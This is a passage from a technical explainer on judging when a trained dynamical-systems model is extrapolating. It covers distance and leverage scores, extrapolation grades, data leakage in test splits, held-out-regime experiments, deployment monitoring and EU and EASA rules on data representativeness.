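### Mahalanobis distance and leverage

*Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how variables move together. If μ is the average of the training states and S their covariance matrix, its square is

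D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.9. A state that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 2.4. If it is 1.5 above in one and 1.5 below in the other, D² is 45, even though neither value is unusual by itself. When two variables follow a bell-shaped distribution, 99 percent of states have a D² below 9.2, so 9.2 is a reasonable threshold. D² can detect new combinations of familiar values, such as the low pressure and strong wind of a tropical cyclone.

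D² works poorly when the data don't form a single cloud. For example, a frictionless pendulum that always swings to 60 degrees traces a closed loop in angle and velocity. The centre of the loop, where the weight hangs still, has a D² of zero, which marks it as the most familiar state possible, even though the pendulum was never in that state. The distance from the centre to the nearest data point would reveal the gap.

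Leverage, which the calculation for the cubic example used, is closely related. For a linear model with a constant term,

h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1).

A common rule of thumb flags any state whose leverage is more than two or three times the training average, p/n, where p is the number of parameters. It is useful for finding influential training points but too strict for judging predictions. With 10,000 common readings and the formula ax, the state x = 2 has a leverage of 0.12, 1,200 times the average. But the standard error of the prediction is σ√h, about a third of the noise in one reading, which is fine if the formula is right. With the formula ax + bx³, the leverage at x = 2 is about 280,000, so whether a state is too far from the data depends on the model as well as the data.

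### The extrapolation grade

Materials scientists use a similar score to decide when an interatomic potential needs new quantum-mechanical calculations. *Active learning of linearly parametrized interatomic potentials* (2016) introduced it for potentials whose energy is a weighted sum of m known functions, so that a row of m numbers describes each configuration. From the training data, an algorithm picks m configurations, the *active set*, whose rows form a square matrix A with as large a determinant as possible. For a new configuration with row b,

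c = bA⁻¹ and γ = the largest |c_j|.

The new row is a weighted sum of the active rows, and the entries of c are the weights. The *extrapolation grade*, γ, is the largest of these weights in absolute value. If a potential fits the active set exactly, its prediction for the new configuration is the same weighted sum of the active energies. A grade of 10 means that an error in one of those energies could grow tenfold in the prediction.

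*Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) counts a grade above 1 as extrapolation. Researchers often accept slightly higher grades. *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) selected configurations for new calculations when the grade reached 2.1 and stopped the run when it exceeded 10.

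Some versions grade each atom's surroundings separately, so that an atom in an unfamiliar position isn't masked by many ordinary ones. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) points out that multiplying one of the functions by a constant leaves the grade unchanged, so the grade doesn't depend on the choice of units. For nonlinear models, the grade relies on a linear approximation around the fitted parameters.

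In the cubic example, the best active set within the common regime is x = 0.058 and x = 0.1, and the grade at x = 2 is about 20,700. Adding a reading at x = 2 changes the active set to 0.1 and 2. The grade at x = 1 is then 7.5, even though the leverage there is only 0.03. The two scores differ because the grade uses only the two readings in the active set and ignores the precision gained from the thousands of others. The high grade still correctly indicates that there is no data between 0.1 and 2.

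### Why nearly every new point lies outside the data

All these scores are meant to separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones. A common way to do this uses the dataset's *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Many people call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) challenge this distinction, arguing that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull, even when it comes from the same distribution as the data.

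This is because a point inside the hull must at least lie within the recorded range of every variable. A new value of one variable falls within the range of n recorded values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 observations of 1,000 independent variables, the probability that a new point falls within every range is (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 14 percent. It is even less likely to be inside the hull, because a thousand points in 1,000 dimensions form a flat shape, like a triangle in a room, and a new point has practically no chance of landing exactly on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the test is useless once there are more dimensions than observations.

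Hull membership can also be too lenient a test in low dimensions. The centre of the pendulum's loop is inside the hull, although the pendulum was never there.

The objection shows that the hull can't separate familiar points from unfamiliar ones, but new points still differ in how unfamiliar they are. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that even in a 64-dimensional space of image features, the test images fell outside the hull, but only by a limited amount. A distance can still be informative if researchers measure it in suitable variables and compare it with the distances of ordinary new episodes.

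The choice of variables matters because irrelevant ones can hide a change in an important one. Suppose a state has 100 independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between two ordinary states is then about 14.1, give or take 1. If one important variable shifts by 5 standard deviations, the typical distance rises only to 15.0, which is within the normal variation. With just two variables, the same shift raises the typical distance from about 1.8 to 5.2, which is far outside the normal variation.

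The distance should therefore include the variables that govern what happens next, and few others. Sometimes one of these is a combination of variables, like the amount of moisture the wind carried to Dubai. Whether to include location is harder to decide, because the Dubai storm was very different from earlier storms there but much more like storms elsewhere. The right comparison depends on whether the model can apply what it learned in one place to another.

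Researchers can also measure distances between a trained network's internal features, but Stefani and colleagues note that a network may give very different inputs nearly the same features. A network that has never seen a strong cyclone might represent one much like a weak cyclone. The distance between them would then be small, and researchers would get no warning that the training set lacks strong cyclones.

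Even a well-chosen distance does not measure error. Near the boundary between two basins of attraction, a tiny change in state can change the outcome, and some of Norton and colleagues' reservoir computers correctly predicted a basin far from where their training trajectories settled.

### What the rules require

The current text of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify relevant data gaps and account for the particular setting in which people will use the system. The article doesn't set a required score, a minimum number of episodes, or a distance threshold.

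These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to a summary by the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope (2026). The Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research.

Aviation is following a separate route, because most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its own specifications in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

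EASA's existing guidance, from 2024, is more specific than the Act. Under it, test data should cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Stefani and colleagues developed their procedure because, as they point out, the guidance doesn't explain how to demonstrate that level. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new edition that would extend the guidance to more automated systems, including ones that operate without a person present. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

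## Testing a model on conditions kept out of its training

A model's performance in conditions missing from its training depends on how it extends what it has learned, so even a complete list of those conditions can't show how well it will do. *Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) compared networks that predict the paths of ships. Some received a ship's position as latitude and longitude, while a variant received it as an offset from the ship's last report. Each network trained on one part of the waters off Denmark or around Houston, then predicted the paths of ships in the rest. The baseline forecast assumed that each ship would keep its speed and course. In the unfamiliar waters, the networks given latitude and longitude made five to eight times the baseline's error, while the variant given offsets made at most 1.2 times the baseline's error.

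Both kinds of network had the same gap in their training data. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also held out smaller blocks of sea in which every position value had appeared elsewhere in the training data. The networks with absolute positions still did badly, because the locations themselves were new.

### How a random split leaks the answers

Researchers usually set aside part of their data for testing. Suppose software randomly assigns four fifths of the hallway pendulum's frames to training and the rest to testing. Then 96 percent of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, a tenth of a second away. A shove that lasts 100 frames will almost certainly have frames in both sets, so a model that has merely memorized the shove will seem good at predicting shoves. This is *leakage*: the training set contains information about the test cases that the model wouldn't have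 in use.

Overlap between training and test data lowers the measured error by widely varying amounts. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) cut a record into overlapping windows before splitting it, which made an LSTM's error look up to 19 percent lower than it was. In the ship study, letting the same ships appear in training and testing lowered the measured error of networks with absolute positions by 23 to 30 percent, and by 62 to 67 percent for much larger ones. With offsets, it lowered the measured error by at most 9 percent.

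Leakage can also be small. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) reports that a score fell only from 0.960 to 0.945 when the test used starting conditions absent from training. Leakage may not explain all of that drop, because the stricter split also halved the number of distinct trajectories in the training set.

Splitting data by time doesn't always keep the test set from resembling the training data. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested networks that separate the surface colours in a picture from its lighting. Compared with a random split, their squared error was about 9 percent higher on later frames from the same scenes and 41 percent higher on new scenes. Later frames still resemble the training data because characters, materials and lighting last through a whole scene.

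The right split depends on what the model will meet in use:

| What will be new in use | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| The date | The last stretch of the record, after a gap |
| The starting state | Whole episodes |
| The place or machine | Every record from some places or machines |
| The regime | Every episode that enters the regime |

The gap in the first row should be long enough for correlations to fade. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.99, the correlation takes 300 frames, or 30 seconds, to fall to 0.05. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) also recommends grouping each recording with everything derived from it, such as overlapping windows or altered copies, before splitting the data. If whole trajectories don't divide neatly, *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) suggests cutting at most one of them into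 two continuous pieces.

### New years and new rivers

In *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lima, Deck and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of LSTM, which predicts a river's daily flow from the runoff in its catchment, on new years and on new catchments. For the new years, they trained it on data from October 1999 to September 2009 and tested it on the same rivers in the ten years before. For the new catchments, they used 928 catchments for training and validation and 399 others for testing.

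| | New years, same catchments | New catchments |
|---|---|---|
| Median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, worldwide | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Catchments where predicting the average flow would be better, worldwide | 8.6% | 24.3% |
| Median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, United States only | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Catchments where predicting the average flow would be better, United States only | 11.3% | 20.8% |

In the median catchment worldwide, the squared error was 40 percent of the flow's variance for years left out of training and 57 percent for catchments left out of training. The operator of a dam with ten years of records needs the first figure, and someone planning a bridge over an unmeasured river needs the second.

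On smaller sets of rivers, Lima and colleagues compared the LSTM with a conventional physics-based model. In new years, the LSTM scored 0.64 and the conventional model 0.56. In new catchments, they scored 0.34 and 0.30. The conventional model's score fell almost as much as the LSTM's, which suggests that new rivers are hard for any model. The comparison is rough because Lima and colleagues didn't know exactly which dates and rivers the conventional model's developers had used to calibrate it.

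The LSTM also had less training data in the second test (at most 928 catchments, compared with up to 1,327 in the first), which may explain some of the gap.

### Removing a regime on purpose

A held-out-regime test with a control separates the effect of a missing regime from the effect of a smaller training set:

1. Define the regime by a rule, such as "any push that sends the weight above 90 degrees". Set some of its episodes aside for testing only.
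2. Make a training set without the regime by deleting all its remaining episodes.
3. Make a control set of the same size by keeping those episodes and deleting others at random.
4. Train several models on each set, with the same settings but different random starting weights.
5. Compare the two groups' errors in the held-out regime and in every other regime, and calculate the uncertainty of each difference.

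The experiment that removed strong cyclones followed essentially this plan, with five networks for each training set.

Some observations of the regime may remain in the training data after step 2, and they are worth counting. When Wang and colleagues restricted their training data to one lobe of the Lorenz system, they accepted any trajectory with less than 1 percent of its points in the other lobe. Several hundred of their 80,000 samples could therefore have come from the "unseen" lobe. The error still rose there, but even a few leftover samples can matter, since a single distant reading transformed the fit in the cubic example.

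This example of step 5 uses invented numbers. Researchers test five models in each group on twelve hard pushes. Removing hard swings from training raises the average error on these pushes by 3.0 degrees, and the increase varies from push to push with a standard deviation of 2.4 degrees. That gives a standard error of 2.4/√12 = 0.69. Retraining also changes a model's average error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, which contributes a standard error of √(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/5) = 0.32. The combined standard error is √(0.69² + 0.32²) = 0.76, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.7 degrees. If the researchers had counted all 1,200 frames of the twelve pushes as independent, the first standard error would have been 0.07 instead of 0.69.

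Confidence intervals from cross-validation need similar care. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested the usual formula on 2,047 datasets, none of them about dynamics, and found that its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 55 percent of the time. The formula treats the folds as independent, although their training sets overlap.

A held-out regime also loses its value if researchers keep using it to choose between models. Roth found that picking the best of several configurations by their test scores raised the reported score by 0.040 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Researchers should therefore keep at least one regime for a final test that they run once.

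### Training on part of a parameter range

In a simulation, researchers can hold out regimes by changing the system's parameters. Mu and Dai (2026), in *Skillful or not the prediction of AI model depends on the enoughness*, presented experiments of this kind at the Japan Geoscience Union's 2026 joint meeting with the American Geophysical Union. They used the Burgers equation, a simple model of a flow, which can take the form

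∂u/∂t + au ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the speed of the flow at position x. The term with a makes fast parts catch up with slow ones and form steep fronts, and the term with ν smooths the fronts out. The ratio a/ν largely determines which effect wins.

Mu and Dai varied the two coefficients to create 600 regimes. In three experiments, they trained models on part of the range and tested them on the rest. The models were accurate within the range they had trained on, but much less so in regimes with different nonlinear behaviour. The conference abstract gives no error figures, so the size of the drop is unclear. Mu and Dai suggest that weather models trained only on past weather may also be less accurate on rare extremes, and they recommend adding simulations. The Burgers experiments alone can't establish this about weather models, but the cyclone experiment is consistent with it.

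A held-out setting can belong to the same regime as the training data. If a and ν both double, for example, the flow goes through exactly the same shapes twice as fast. To test a model on new behaviour, researchers have to hold out a range of the ratio a/ν, not just some pairs of a and ν.

Models with built-in physical structure can do better on the same equation. *A Multi-Resolution Finite-Volume Inspired Deep Learning Framework for Spatiotemporal Dynamics Prediction* (2026) tested networks at three ratios absent from training. An ordinary network became much less accurate, while two networks with built-in structure did not. In *Subgrid-Scale Parameterization in Burgers' Equation Using Structure-Preserving Neural Networks and Entropy Variables* (2026), a network with built-in physical limits handled stronger forcing and sudden jumps in the starting state, neither of which was in its training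 data.

The choice of score can change which training mixture looks better, so it helps to report both absolute and relative error. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three mixtures of equal size, from mostly simple to mostly complex flows. They then tested the networks under 25 combinations of conditions, only three of which were in the training data. When the state changed faster or slower between frames than in training, the average error was 0.436 with the simple mixture and 0.424 with the complex one. But the complex mixture looked worse when error was divided by the same network's error under the trained conditions, with a ratio of 4.98 compared with 4.33. Its ratio was higher because its error was lower by a larger proportion under the trained conditions than under the new ones.

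### Whether the next hundred examples should be common or rare

A held-out test measures how a model performs on a regime when it has trained on no examples of it. To decide how many examples to collect, researchers can draw a *learning curve* for each regime. They train models with different numbers of rare episodes, keep everything else fixed, and measure the error on the same test episodes each time. They then do the same for the common episodes. When the number of episodes is small, they should repeat the training with several random selections, because the error depends heavily on which 25 pushes are in the set.

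The numbers in this example are invented. A pendulum model has trained on 400 gentle episodes and up to 200 hard ones:

| Hard episodes in training | Error in hard swings (degrees) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 2.4 |

The curve 1 + 20/√n fits these errors and predicts that another hundred hard episodes would lower the error from 2.41 to 2.15. Suppose a second set of runs gives an error of 0.1 + 4/√n in gentle swings, where n is now the number of gentle episodes. A hundred more gentle episodes would lower that error from 0.300 to 0.279. Based on the same runs, those episodes would also lower the error in hard swings by 0.05, because the two regimes share some structure.

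Weighting these gains by how often each regime occurs gives the fall in the overall error:

| Next hundred episodes | Hallway, 1% hard swings | Museum, 30% hard swings |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Hard | 0.003 | 0.078 |

The researchers should collect hard swings for the museum and gentle ones for the hallway. Hard swings become the better choice when they make up more than about 9 percent of use. They are also the better choice for the hallway if an error on a hard swing is 100 times as serious as one on a gentle swing. If hard swings cost more to record, the researchers should compare the gain per unit of cost.

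The fitted curve is much more reliable for predicting the effect of the next hundred hard episodes than of the next ten thousand. A second curve, 5 × (25/n)^0.35, has no floor and fits the four errors almost as well. The two curves predict similar gains from the next hundred hard episodes, 0.26 degrees for the first and 0.32 for the second. But with 10,000 hard episodes, the first predicts an error of 1.2 degrees and the second only 0.6.

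### Letting the model run on its own output

A one-step test gives the model a real state as input every time, but in a long forecast the model's input is its own previous output. Small errors can then lead it into states that no real trajectory visits, as happened with the reservoir computers whose forecasts diverged to infinity.

Suppose each step adds an error of 0.001 and multiplies the existing error by g. After T steps, the error is

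0.001 × (gᵀ − 1)/(g − 1).

After ten steps, the error is 0.009 with g = 0.98 and 0.011 with g = 1.02, so a short test can hardly distinguish the two models. After 500 steps, the first model's error has levelled off at 0.05, while the second's would be about 1,000.

Chu and colleagues tested 160 combinations of model and equation. The error in the first step was strongly correlated with the average error over ten steps (rank correlation 0.86), but almost unrelated to how fast the error grew (0.04). The kind of network with the largest average first-step error also had the slowest average error growth.

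Long forecasts of a chaotic system drift from the real trajectory, so researchers compare the statistics of a model's long free runs with those of the real system. They look at how often each value occurs, how quickly correlations fade and how energy divides between large and small scales.

*Modelisation of chaotic systems with a latent Stochastic Differential Equation* applies these checks to a model trained on trajectories of 800 steps. The model ran for 2,000 steps from a new starting state without breaking down. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it matched the average, spread and skewness of the values but not their kurtosis. Kurtosis depends strongly on the most extreme values, so the model may misrepresent rare states. The reference statistics also came from the same ten trajectories used for training, so the comparison could not have shown whether the model missed a rare state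 absent from all ten.

Free runs also have to be long. If a regime takes up 1 percent of the time and each visit lasts ten steps, a run of 2,000 steps contains about two visits, which is far too few to check how often the regime occurs.

A model that predicts a range of possible futures needs to be tested for *interval coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted range. If the model's uncertainty is right and follows a bell curve, 68.3 percent of true values should lie within one standard deviation of the average forecast and 99.7 percent within three. On the test part of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data, the shares were 54 and 95 percent. About 5 percent of values therefore fell outside the wider range, about 17 times the expected 0.3 percent.

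The same paper compared versions of the model trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 trajectories. A check of the attractor's shape alone would have favoured five trajectories over ten, even though the version trained on five was badly overconfident. Each extra trajectory added both volume and diversity, so the experiment doesn't show which of them improved the coverage.

Coverage should also be calculated separately for each regime. If a rare regime makes up 5 percent of the data, a model can cover 95 percent of all values while covering only half of those in the rare regime.

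### Watching the model in use

Once a model is in use, people can compare each new input with the training data, using one of the distance scores from the previous section, and raise an alarm when the distance is too large. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because if it flags one ordinary frame in a thousand, a camera taking ten frames a second will set off 36 false alarms an hour. Counting all the flagged frames in an episode as one alarm makes the number more manageable.

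Another warning sign is disagreement between several trained models. Write the error of model i as b + dᵢ, where b is the error that all the models share and dᵢ is its own deviation. The average squared error is then

b² + (variance of the dᵢ)

but the spread of the forecasts reveals only the second term. If five models are all wrong by about 5 degrees and differ from one another by 0.3, they look precise. Models that trained on the same data can easily share an error. When Hurricane Lee was about to intensify, all five networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that it would weaken. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason for caution, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy in an unfamiliar state. A model of a different design, or one based on physical equations, is less likely to share the same error.

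Operators should log each unfamiliar case with the input, the forecast and what happened. These cases show which data to collect next, and operators should keep some out of training for later tests. The log should also include a random sample of ordinary cases, because the alarms can miss failures.

The random sample can also be used to test whether failures have become too common. Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 percent and the sample contains 300 independent cases. At that rate, the expected number of failures is three, and eight or more would occur only about 1 percent of the time, so eight failures are a strong sign that the rate is too high. Fewer than eight are only weak evidence that the rate is acceptable, because a model with twice the acceptable rate would stay below eight about three times out of four.

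The failures have to come from real outcomes or a trusted simulator. *Learning to Test* (2026) used this kind of test to detect when too many trajectories of a weight on a spring broke a limit. When a neural network predicted the trajectories, the test often missed a real excess near the limit because the network predicted too few violations.

An alarm is useful only if there is something to fall back on, such as a conventional model, a slower and safer setting, or a person. The fallback can be crude. In unfamiliar waters, predictions that assumed a ship would keep its speed and course were far more accurate than those from the networks that used absolute positions. Operators should test the fallback in the held-out conditions too, since it may also fail there.

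### What a passed test licenses

Passing a held-out-regime test shows that this kind of model, trained in this way, extended what it had learned to that regime. It may still fail in another regime missing from its training data, where something new, like the glue on the track, could affect the system.

The number of test episodes limits the claim further. If a model handles all 20 episodes in a test, and the episodes are independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure holds only if the episodes are typical of those the model will be used on.

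Developers normally return the held-out data to the training set and retrain before deployment, so the deployed model differs from the one tested and needs its own test on episodes it has never seen. It needs another test after any later retraining, change of sensor or move to a new place.
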